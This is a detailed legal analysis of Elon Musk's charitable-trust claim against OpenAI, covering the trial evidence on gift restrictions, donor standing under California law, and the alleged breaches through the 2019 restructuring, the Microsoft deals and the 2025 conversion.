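A better answer is that a charity can change its mission, as OpenAI did when it dropped the open-source language from its certificate in 2020. OpenAI could have used a general-purpose gift under either version of the certificate, but money given only for open-source work would still have been restricted to that work after the amendment. A term can therefore be redundant when the donor sets it and become a restriction later. This helps Musk more with openness than with nonprofit status. "Stay a nonprofit" describes what kind of organization may hold the money, which is not quite the same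 as a purpose to spend it on, and the hospital example has no comparable term.

Musk's lawyers also argued that the general-purpose rule applies only to donors from the public, not to people who found the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers called this "novel, and unsupported" but did not have to rule on it. She also noted that at the hearing the lawyers had repeatedly cited the wrong comment to the Restatement, one about trusts with indefinite beneficiaries.

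On the remaining question, whether Musk had attached the terms, she found a genuine dispute and cited his deposition, the testimony he had given under oath before trial. OpenAI had cited his deposition for the opposite conclusion and called it "dispositive", but the passage is blacked out in the public copy of its motion.

The judge treated Musk's claim as a toss-up in the first ruling and as fit for trial in the second, mostly because the two motions required different showings. Even odds are not enough to win an injunction, but they are enough to defeat a motion for summary judgment. The judge's view of the law did change, however, and the judge now held that terms matching a charity's mission could create a trust.

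She did not find in either ruling that a trust existed. In the January ruling, she calls Musk "the settlor of the trust" when discussing his right to sue, but she was reading the evidence in his favor, as she had to at summary judgment.

### The trial evidence on restrictions

At trial, Musk had to prove that he had probably attached the terms to his gifts. Jared Birchall, who testified on 30 April, was the witness best placed to know about any paperwork because he runs Musk's family office, the private firm that manages his money. The Verge's courtroom updates, which appear alongside Lawler's *Here's how Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima ended up...* (2026), describe a summary of about 60 donations to OpenAI. Birchall said that Musk had directed the donations and that he himself had helped carry out every one.

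Birchall described no restrictions on the gifts. Reece (2026) quoted a TechCrunch recap from the last week of the trial, which reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked every witness to describe specific restrictions and that none had done so. Besides Birchall, the recap named Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, and Shivon Zilis, his adviser.

Their answers hurt Musk's case because a settlor has to express the intention to create a trust. Birchall would probably have seen any terms Musk put in writing when he gave the money, but was less likely to know what Musk had told Altman in conversation. Zilis's answer is harder to discount because she carried messages between Musk and the other founders in September 2017, when they were arguing about this subject.

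Some of the documents raised with Birchall connect the money to OpenAI's structure. In an email about the pause in quarterly donations, he wrote that a payment "was ready to go out" when he learned that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever the funding would stop until they agreed on the right path. So the founders knew that Musk's future support depended on what they decided. But withholding future donations is different from restricting how earlier ones could be used. The Verge's reporter noted that the founders were then discussing how to set up the for-profit that Musk wanted, so this pause does not show that he was insisting on a nonprofit.

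Musk's ultimatum of 20 September 2017 is better evidence for him. He told the others to continue as a nonprofit or lose his funding, which is the closest thing in the record to a written term. But a donor cannot normally add conditions to money already given outright, so on this evidence alone any trust would have covered only a minority of the $38 million. To cover the rest, he would have needed terms from 2015 or 2016.

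Birchall also wrote to Zilis about the term sheet, a summary OpenAI prepared for investors in its for-profit arm. He called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fit the story of a noble cause pursued for humanity rather than money. But in the part of the email that The Verge quoted, he asked whether Altman would offer Musk a board seat and did not mention any conditions on Musk's gifts.

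Quartz (2026) reported that Musk testified he had given purely for a charitable purpose. That does not distinguish a trust from an ordinary donation, because a general-purpose gift to a charity is also charitable. He came closer to describing a trust term when he told the jury that Altman had reassured him, in conversation and in writing, that OpenAI was committed to being open source and a charity, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*.

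William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk whether he had had a lawyer set terms and conditions for his donations. According to The Verge, Musk answered, "No, but it was obviously started as a nonprofit," and pointed to the founding charter's rule against private financial benefit. His answer is very close to OpenAI's own argument, because when asked for his own terms, he cited the charter that governed everyone's gifts.

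Emails that Savitt showed the jury also weakened the case for the open-source term. In them, Musk discussed how much OpenAI should publish, and in one he replied "yup" to the suggestion that it should become less open as AI advanced. A donor who had given strictly on the condition of open source would probably have objected. Musk could answer that his version of the term had always allowed secrecy on safety grounds.

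Musk's use of the word "charity" is a lesser issue. Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) noted that he kept calling OpenAI a charity although the word does not appear in its 2015 launch announcement. The certificate of incorporation limits OpenAI to charitable and educational purposes, so he was entitled to use the word.

The clearest instructions in the record concern four Tesla cars. OpenAI said in its motion that Musk had named four employees to receive them and that those four got them as bonuses. If this was a restricted gift, OpenAI honored the restriction. At trial Musk testified that he had given the cars to the employees personally, although both sides had already agreed that they were a donation to OpenAI. The cars show that Musk could specify how a gift should be used when he wanted to, which makes the lack of similar instructions for the cash more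 noticeable.

### What the lawyers and the judge told the jury

In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the trust came from OpenAI's state charter and the mission statement on its website, Local News Matters reported. He described the purpose of the gifts as safe AI that would benefit humanity and not enrich any individual. That purpose is broader than the two terms Musk relied on in January, and closer to OpenAI's mission statement. Molo also pointed out that Musk could easily have set up a for-profit, as he had for all his other companies. That is good evidence that the nonprofit form mattered to Musk, though not that he made it a condition of his gifts.

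Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, mocked the idea that Musk's donations had come with "specific strings attached" that would last forever. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported her saying that no testimony or evidence showed any restriction. That claim goes too far, since Musk's own testimony was evidence. Local News Matters reported a more careful version of her argument, that Musk was the only witness on either side who supported his account of the conditions. Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest* reported that at least one juror nodded slightly as Eddy said nobody had made Musk any formal commitments.

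Gonzalez Rogers then instructed the jurors that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, while one for specific purposes does. Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans* quotes her example, "a gift to a hospital to support medical research on a particular disease". This is narrower than the Restatement's example, a gift for medical research, and in January she had stressed how broad a purpose could be. The change probably made Musk's task harder. A juror who took the new example literally would have looked for a similarly narrow purpose, and developing AI safely and openly sounds more like medical research in general than research on one disease.

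The jurors never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, because the question of timing came first on the verdict form and they stopped there, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

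## Whether a donor may sue to enforce a charitable trust

Even if Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, he might not be able to sue to enforce it. A plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, and American courts traditionally denied it to donors. *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a CALI casebook chapter, explains that under the old common-law rule, a donor could not sue to enforce the terms of a completed gift, even one made in trust.

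This can surprise people used to business corporations, where shareholders can sue the directors. A commentary in ProMarket (2024), published a month after Musk's first complaint, warned against that comparison. It called Musk "surely the wrong person" to bring the claim, but said it was unclear whether anyone else would.

### Why attorneys general enforce charitable trusts

A private trust has identifiable beneficiaries, such as the settlor's children, who can sue a trustee for misusing the money. A charity usually serves a large and indefinite group, such as the sick or, in OpenAI's case, humanity. Nobody in the group has a clear right to sue, and few would want to pay for a lawsuit. The state attorney general therefore sues on the public's behalf. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), the main California decision on the subject, Justice Traynor wrote that this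 practice goes back to early common law.

Courts have worried that if any donor could sue, charities might have to spend their donations on fighting lawsuits from people who disliked a decision. They have also worried that many breaches will go unchallenged if only the attorney general can sue, because the office may never hear of them and has much other work. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on California law, describes this as a tension between making charities use gifts as intended and protecting them from harassment by "any minor donor".

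Both worries applied to Musk's case. He was a major donor who knew OpenAI's early history better than any state official could, but he also owned a competitor, and OpenAI was countersuing him for harassment.

### *Holt* and the "special interest" test

*Holt* concerned a California charity that trained osteopathic physicians. In 1961 most of its trustees voted to seek approval as a conventional medical school and drop "osteopathic" from its name. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general had reviewed the plan, found no harm to the public interest, and refused the three trustees relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name. The office argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case.

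The California Supreme Court let the three trustees sue, holding that a trustee "or other person having a sufficient special interest" may enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general. Traynor wrote that the worry about harassment did not apply to trustees, because they are few and it is their job to run the charity. He also held that the attorney general had used the wrong test. Money given to train osteopaths has to be used for that, even if a conventional medical school would serve the public just as well.

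The opinion is less clear about donors. Traynor wrote that donors who direct their gifts to certain purposes have an interest in how a charity uses them, which helps Musk. But he also quoted an older case that allowed only people with a "definite interest in the property" to object, such as a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back if the recipient breaks the terms). Musk had told the court he had no reversionary interest.

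Musk would have had a much easier case for standing if he had stayed on OpenAI's board, because *Holt* plainly covers current directors. But he resigned in 2018, six years before he sued.

### The UCLA chair

The California case closest to Musk's is *L.B. Research*, in which a donor did enforce the terms of a gift. In July 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million to the UCLA Foundation for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. As Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, recounted, both sides signed an agreement that worked as follows:

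1. The professor had to be a trained cardiac surgeon with a record of research, and the money had to support basic science.
2. UCLA had to send the donor yearly accounts and a short report on the work.
3. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco for the same purpose.

L.B. Research sued in October 2003. It alleged that UCLA had given the chair to an unqualified person, over the objections of the donor and the attorney general, and had then refused to transfer the money. UCLA replied that the gift was a charitable trust, which only the attorney general could enforce. The trial judge agreed and ended the case.

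The appeals court reversed. Its main holding was that the donor could sue to enforce the agreement because it was a conditional contract, not a trust. Vogel added that the donor could have sued even if it had been a trust, because the attorney general's power "does not in this type of case deprive the donor of standing".

In her January 2026 ruling (available on FindLaw), Gonzalez Rogers relied on this second point but presented it as the court's reason for rejecting UCLA's argument. She did not mention that the court had found a contract. The second point still supports donor standing, since Vogel wrote that the donor had standing "in either event", but it is a weaker precedent than Gonzalez Rogers suggested.

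The two sides also disagreed about what "this type of case" meant. OpenAI said it meant a gift that the donor could take back. Gonzalez Rogers correctly answered that the $1 million in L.B. Research would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. But L.B. Research had a signed agreement with a penalty for breaking it, and Musk had neither.

### The two Restatements

Gonzalez Rogers first accepted Musk's standing in March 2025, in a footnote that cited "the modern trend". Two editions of the Restatement of Trusts show this trend. Section 391 of the second edition, from 1959, allows the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest to sue, but expressly excludes "the settlor or his heirs". Section 94 of the third edition, from 2012, adds the settlor. According to a comment in the third edition, settlors have a special interest in the trust's purpose, and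 letting them sue honors donors' reasonable expectations and improves enforcement.

OpenAI objected that California had never adopted this change. A federal court deciding a state-law claim has to apply the state's current law rather than predict how its courts might change it. The Restatement calls the new rule a "departure" from traditional doctrine. OpenAI also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeals decision, which called it "well established" that a settlor who keeps no reversionary interest cannot sue.

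The judge replied that *Holt* had made the Second Restatement part of California trust law, and that California courts now look to the updated Third Restatement without having to adopt each provision separately. She noted that the state's Probate Code adopts the common law of trusts, which changes as courts decide new cases.

That is a fair account of how California courts use the Restatement in general, but it is less convincing on this rule. *Holt* endorsed section 391, which did not let settlors sue. As OpenAI pointed out, the most recent appeals decision she cited, *Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous* (2022), concerned possible beneficiaries of a trust, not its settlor. She wrote that OpenAI had cited "no new case law", but its motion cited *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media*. In that case, another federal trial judge had read *L.B. Research* narrowly in April 2025, a month after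 her first ruling. *Jimirro* did not bind her, but she should have addressed *Patton*, which her ruling does not mention.

She also found that Musk had a special interest under *Holt*, apart from his standing as a settlor. She relied mainly on the comment to section 94, so this finding depends heavily on the same disputed rule.

### Section 5142 and the Delaware charter

Musk also relied on section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust by a nonprofit corporation. The list includes the corporation, its officers and directors, the attorney general or an approved relator, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets.

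OpenAI argued that section 5142 did not apply because it is incorporated in Delaware. The code defines the "corporation" in that section as one organized under California's nonprofit law, with limited exceptions, and covers out-of-state corporations in a separate chapter. OpenAI also invoked the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal management. Its lawyers said no court had ever applied section 5142 to a corporation from another state.

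Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in a footnote. The doctrine does not apply when another state has a closer connection to the dispute, and OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California, where the alleged breaches also happened. She concluded that Musk qualified "given his special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest".

The statute lists neither of those interests. The closest one it lists is a contractual interest, and Musk had given up his contract claim three months earlier. Her footnote also doesn't answer OpenAI's argument about the code's definitions. This looks like the most vulnerable of her grounds for standing.

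Musk also invoked section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires charities to use donations for the purposes they declared when asking for them. OpenAI said that only the attorney general could enforce the statute, and that it did not cover requests to a charity's own members, which Musk was until 2018. The January ruling did not rely on the statute, but the parties returned to it at trial. On 30 April 2026 Musk argued that it empowered him to "vindicate his rights", and OpenAI denied having created a trust, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

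### Giving through donor-advised funds

OpenAI's other main objection rested on Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes and so requires a plaintiff to show harm to a legally protected interest of his own. OpenAI argued that Musk no longer had such an interest because he had given up his money to YC.org and the donor-advised funds in return for tax benefits. Its lawyers said that if anyone was the settlor of a trust at OpenAI, it was these intermediaries.

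They relied mostly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab and sued because he thought it charged excessive fees. Laurel Beeler, a federal trial judge, dismissed the case in 2021 for lack of standing (Tax Notes, *Donor Lacks Standing to Sue Over Management of Donor-Advised Fund*, 2021). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed the following year. Pinkert had kept the right to advise which charities would receive his money, but no say over the money used for fees, so the fees did not take anything he still had a right to.

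Gonzalez Rogers distinguished Musk's case from Pinkert's in three ways. Pinkert sued the fund over its fees, whereas Musk sued the charity that ultimately received the money. Musk based his claim on his right to advise the funds to give to OpenAI, which he had kept and used. Finally, Beeler herself had distinguished *L.B. Research* because the gift in that case was restricted and Pinkert's was not, and Musk said his was restricted too.

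She added that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's standing, a large share of charitable trusts would go mostly unenforced. This is her best argument, because the sponsor of a donor-advised fund has little reason to sue a charity over terms the sponsor did not write. On OpenAI's view, the attorney general would often be the only person left to enforce those terms.

Gonzalez Rogers's point about Musk's advisory right is weaker. The funds followed his advice each time, so nobody interfered with that right, and it did not include a say in what OpenAI did with the money afterward. OpenAI said that no court had let a donor sue a charity over money that had come through such a fund. Gonzalez Rogers cited no such case, so her ruling may be the first.

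### What the attorneys general did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refused in April 2025 to join Musk's suit. PYMNTS reported that Bonta's office decided Musk had not justified its involvement. Musk's application for relator status also failed, so he could not sue in the state's name and had to rely on his own standing.

Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware were meanwhile reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. Neither objected, and it closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that the two offices had reviewed the restructuring for over a year, and that the negotiations had led to changes, including provisions confirming that the nonprofit stayed in control. OpenAI called the outcome an approval, although the documents were only a memorandum of understanding with California and a letter of non-objection from Delaware.

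Musk asked the judge to keep all of this from the jury. Gonzalez Rogers mostly agreed in the District Court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), dated 25 March. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the restructuring had involved conversations and negotiations with both attorneys general, but could not describe the details or what the offices had decided. She excluded the press releases, the memorandum and the Delaware letter. Nobody from either office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine.

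OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors in her closing argument that the nonprofit operated under the oversight of "not 1 but 2 state attorneys general", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. She did not say that the attorneys general had approved anything, though a juror could easily have assumed they had.

The attorneys general's decisions did not settle Musk's claim because they had reviewed the 2025 restructuring, while Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken the terms of his own gifts, starting years earlier. His nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that he was concerned with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. California's memorandum also states that it has "no impact on any other case". In *Holt*, an attorney general's finding that a change would not hurt the public did not stop the trustees' suit.

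The attorneys general's decisions were more relevant to what Musk could win. In 2024 he had asked the judge to block the restructuring unless they approved it, and OpenAI later quoted that request back to him. In April 2026 he asked for any recovery to go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI said this meant he was suing on the nonprofit's behalf. That is a derivative claim, and Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled in 2025 that he lacked standing to bring one. Being a settlor might let him enforce the terms of his own gifts, but it did not entitle him to sue on the charity's behalf.

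### Criticism and the appeal

Most of the scholarly criticism concerns donor standing in general, not the details of the ruling. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) three months after the ruling that "as a general rule" a donor cannot sue when a charity changes course. OpenAI's motion quoted Iris Goodwin, who wrote in a 2005 law review article that "nearly all the modern American authorities" deny standing to donors who have not expressly kept a right to take the gift back. Her article predates the Third Restatement's section on standing, but it shows how far Gonzalez Rogers's ruling is from the traditional position.

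Others see the law moving, though unevenly, toward letting donors sue. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions* describes a "considerable, but by no means consistent" loosening of the rules, and *A Charitable Catch-22* treats *L.B. Research* as the start of a change in California. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, the Roundtable has introduced a model bill in several states that would give donors a way to sue.

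Musk has said he will appeal, and Andhov and Murray, in *Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI*, expect the appeals court to consider only a narrow question, perhaps timing. But standing could also come up, because the winner at trial may defend the judgment with arguments the trial judge rejected. The objection about donor-advised funds is the most likely to come up, since Article III requires federal courts to check their own power to hear a case, even if neither side raises the issue. If the Ninth Circuit accepted that objection, it would end the federal trust claim without deciding whether Musk had sued too late. He could then try a California court, which Article III does not bind, but he would face the same timing problem there.

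The dispute over the Restatements would matter more if Musk won on timing and the trust claim went back for another trial. The Ninth Circuit could then ask the California Supreme Court whether a settlor with no reversionary interest may sue, a question that court has never directly decided.

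## How OpenAI is said to have breached the trust, and its defence

A trustee breaches a charitable trust by using its property for something other than the stated purpose. Even if Musk's gifts created a trust, he had to show that the defendants had done this with his money or with what it paid for. In the January 2026 ruling, available on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers summarized his allegation as "effectively converting OpenAI into a for-profit, closed source entity". That process ran from 2019 to 2025, and the two sides disagreed about whether any step broke the terms.

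A claim that OpenAI misused Musk's cash itself would be hard to prove. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who testified for OpenAI, traced the donations and said that OpenAI had spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission, Local News Matters reported. Musk had a better argument about what the money bought. It helped pay for offices and for researchers, who produced valuable technology. Trust property generally includes whatever a trustee acquires with it, so a trust could have covered the technology even after the cash was spent. But other donors gave more than two thirds of the charitable money OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020, so Musk's trust could have covered only part of what the lab produced.

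### The 2019 transfers

OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It then moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all of its employees, into the for-profit. OpenAI's corporate representative testified to this, and nobody disputes it. In return, the nonprofit received an equity stake, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

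Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI treated the nonprofit as a "shell", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged on cross-examination that he knew of no grants, research or open-sourced technology the nonprofit had produced, and of no full-time employees there before March 2026. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the jury that the nonprofit had hired staff only a month before the trial and that they mostly made grants rather than doing AI research, Bloomberg Government reported.

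OpenAI replied that it could not have done the research without the transfers. In a timeline of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) wrote that its progress by early 2017 had shown AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and investors are unlikely to put billions into a subsidiary that has neither the technology nor the staff.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee who testified for Musk, agreed that commercial AI products required large amounts of computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her view is plausible if the mission was to make AI safe for everyone, but much less so if it was to build AGI before Google did, which is how the founders talked about it in 2015.

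OpenAI also called Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer, to show that its structure was ordinary. He found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said a subsidiary could also be much larger than its parent, citing a Pennsylvania trust that runs a school for underprivileged children and owns the $30 billion Hershey candy company.

His figures are good evidence that a charity may own a business, but they have little bearing on the 2019 transfers. The Hershey trust earns money from candy and still runs the school itself, whereas OpenAI moved its research, which was its main charitable activity, into the business. A charity that had transferred its core work to a company with outside investors would have been a closer comparison.

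### Whether the nonprofit stayed in control

A charity can raise the capital it needs in a way that leaves it powerless, but OpenAI replied that its nonprofit had stayed in charge. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that the nonprofit retained control and that only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Hemel testified that most of the nonprofits he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had.

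Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not always want this control to last. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. One aim was to take formal control away from the nonprofit to "mitigate private benefit risk". In tax law, private benefit arises when a charity's work enriches insiders. Removing the charity from control would have reduced the legal risk but not the enrichment. OpenAI never carried out this part of the plan, so it is better evidence of what Altman was willing to do than of a breach.

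In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, which shows that its power was real, but he was back as chief executive five days later and two independent directors resigned. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire him, said in recorded testimony that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described growing doubts about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit. Molo relied heavily on this testimony.

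It is less clear how the testimony about Altman's honesty helped prove Musk's claim. Directors who fail to supervise a chief executive may breach their general duties to the charity, but the attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing those duties. Musk was suing over the terms of his own gifts, so he needed evidence that poor oversight had led OpenAI to abandon those terms. The testimony was only indirect evidence of this.

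Campbell testified that OpenAI had dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and another that worked on keeping AI under human control. Safety was part of the purpose Molo described in his closing argument, but it was not one of the two terms Musk had relied on in January. Gonzalez Rogers limited discussion of the subject, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," according to Local News Matters.

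### The profit cap and the Microsoft deals

OpenAI presented the cap on investors' returns as a safeguard for the mission, since any profit above it would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. For OpenAI LP as a whole, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the company had to reach it before the nonprofit received a share of the residual returns. Musk's lawyers called the cap "illusory". That was a fair description of it in 2019, when OpenAI had hardly any products. The cap looks less absurd now that OpenAI is valued at about $852 billion, but it would still have put an enormous sum ahead of the nonprofit's share.

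Musk did not object to capped profits in principle. Asked about them at trial, he said it depended on how high the cap was, as Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, reported. He accepted Microsoft's first two investments in OpenAI because its returns were capped, but he said the third amounted to stealing the charity. The January ruling gives the terms of all three:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
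|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

Molo told the jury that the 2023 deal was far larger than the others and gave Microsoft broader rights to OpenAI's technology, Local News Matters reported. Musk had complained to Altman about the deal at the time, calling it "a bait and switch" in a text message, according to Courthouse News.

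Relative to the money invested, the 2023 cap was much tighter than the 2019 cap Musk accepted. The 2023 deal stands out because its cap rises by 20 percent a year. At that rate, the cap doubles in about four years and may never limit anything. The annual increase is the strongest support for Musk's distinction, and it fits his testimony that a very high cap is no cap at all.

Musk had a legal reason to choose 2023, because a court was more likely to treat complaints about earlier events as too late. But by accepting the 2019 investment, he made it harder to argue that the transfers that year were a breach. He answered that OpenAI had hidden how much it was moving out of the nonprofit.

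### Closed models and exclusive licenses

Along with the 2019 investment, Microsoft signed a development agreement with both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP. Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train their models and be their only cloud computing supplier. In return it got an exclusive license to commercialize one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open source that model. In September 2020 OpenAI announced that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, the language model that preceded the one behind ChatGPT. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 expanded Microsoft's rights.

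If open source was a term of Musk's gifts, the 2019 license looks like the clearest breach of it. Musk's version of the term allowed secrecy for safety reasons, but the license kept technology secret for a commercial partner's benefit. Yet he testified that he had no problem with the 2019 deal. He publicly objected to the GPT-3 license, and said at trial that Altman then reassured him that OpenAI could still release its technology.

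OpenAI argued that it had never promised to publish everything, and it could point to the loose wording of its certificate and to Musk's own emails. Savitt, its lead lawyer, also got Musk to admit that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models. That hurt Musk's credibility more than his legal argument, since xAI never took charitable donations on the condition that it would publish its work. GeekWire reported that Microsoft and OpenAI recently made Microsoft's license non-exclusive, but that change would not undo any earlier breach of the trust.

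### The executives' equity

Molo argued that OpenAI's executives had sought personal gain through stock grants and deals with companies in which they had a financial interest, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers accuse OpenAI of deception in close of mega-trial* (2026). His main example was Brockman, whose stake in the for-profit is now worth $30 billion. Brockman had invested no money, and he never gave the nonprofit the $100,000 he had once promised in the hope of encouraging other donors. Molo repeated the $30 billion figure several times in his closing, Local News Matters reported. Sutskever, whom Musk did not sue, has a stake worth $7 billion.

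The case against Altman is harder to make. He testified that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, and that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million in its early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers concentrated on Altman's outside investments. He owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion developer Helion Energy and the AI chipmaker Cerebras, both of which have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed Musk's separate claim for self-dealing in 2025, so Musk could use these deals only as evidence for his remaining claims.

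Brockman's stake, now worth $30 billion, is an extraordinary return on a charity's research, and his private notes about reaching $1 billion made it look worse. But the stake reached that value after years of growth, and a charity may pay its staff reasonable compensation. Altman had proposed startup-like pay in his first email to Musk about the lab. A jury would have had to decide whether equity without a fixed value was still compensation or was the private gain that the certificate forbids.

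### The 2025 restructuring and the $200 billion stake

The October 2025 restructuring replaced capped returns with ordinary shares. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* noted that the new public benefit corporation can earn unlimited returns for its investors, and Microsoft's caps also disappeared. Musk's own test allowed outside investment only if the cap was low enough, so removing the cap should have been the clearest breach. But he could not have based his original case on it, because he sued more than a year before the restructuring closed.

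OpenAI answered that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the company and had become very rich. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* valued the foundation's equity at about $130 billion. By the time of the trial it was worth roughly $200 billion, a figure defense lawyers cited repeatedly. They said their clients had not stolen a charity but had created one of the best-funded in the world.

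David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's expert on nonprofits, disagreed with this way of measuring success. Much of his testimony concerned the 2023 Microsoft deal, but he also criticized the 2025 transaction. He said that in both cases the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked whether OpenAI had to leave any part of its mission undone for lack of money. Schizer replied that OpenAI could have had more if the board had done its job.

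John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, said Schizer's opinions were repeatedly wrong and that some lacked quantitative analysis. He agreed that the nonprofit would own a larger share of the business if it had refused outside investment, but said "the pie would have been significantly smaller", according to TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI’s expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026).

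Coates was right that Schizer needed numbers to show the nonprofit got a bad price, but Schizer mainly criticised the procedure. A board that gives away valuable rights without finding out what they are worth has been careless, even if the deal turns out well. Coates's comparison also leaves out a third possibility, in which OpenAI took outside investment but bargained harder for the nonprofit. Neither expert's reported testimony shows how much more the nonprofit could have obtained.

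In his closing argument, Molo said that someone who robs a bank of $1 million cannot defend himself by saying, "Oh, I left $100 million in the bank." The comparison works if the value that went to Microsoft and the executives already belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI argued that most of this value did not exist until Microsoft paid for the computers. On that account, Microsoft's money also helped create what the nonprofit kept, which the comparison leaves out.

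Still, the $200 billion is not a complete defense to a claim for breach of trust. Under *Holt*, the osteopathic college case, restricted money must go to its stated purpose even if another use would do as much good. So if Musk's terms bound OpenAI, making the nonprofit rich would not excuse breaking them. The $200 billion would matter much more in deciding whether the nonprofit had suffered any loss.

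### Musk's own for-profit plans

OpenAI's lawyers spent much of the trial arguing that Musk could not have made nonprofit status a term of the trust, because he had been willing to give it up himself. By OpenAI's account, Musk and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit was the next step. That autumn he asked for a majority of the equity, full control and the job of chief executive. In September Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. to serve as the for-profit, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

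The terms would have given Musk four seats on a planned board of twelve, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever one each, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk would have outvoted the other founders four to three until new directors joined. This fits his message from the time, quoted by NBC Bay Area, that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly" as the board grew.

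Altman testified that Musk would not put the promise to give up control in a contract. He recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, and Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. The others rejected his terms. A few months later, Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla instead, and they turned that down too. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said Musk's lawyers had avoided the Tesla idea because it "hurts his ego and his case".

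Musk did not deny the 2017 plan. He testified that since he would have provided almost all the money, "it seems like initial control would make sense", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He said his share would have shrunk as others invested. He had no objection to for-profit AI companies, he said, only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". When Savitt asked why he had never set up a nonprofit to develop AGI if he thought it so important, Musk replied that he had done so by creating OpenAI.

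This answer is weaker because the founders were discussing a for-profit arm to fund OpenAI's own research, not a separate company that would leave OpenAI alone, and the Tesla plan would have tied the lab to a car company with public shareholders. Musk said at trial that any for-profit had to be a small adjunct to the nonprofit. Eddy told the jury that Musk had made this up, and she showed them exhibits in which he had not objected to raising as much as $10 billion.

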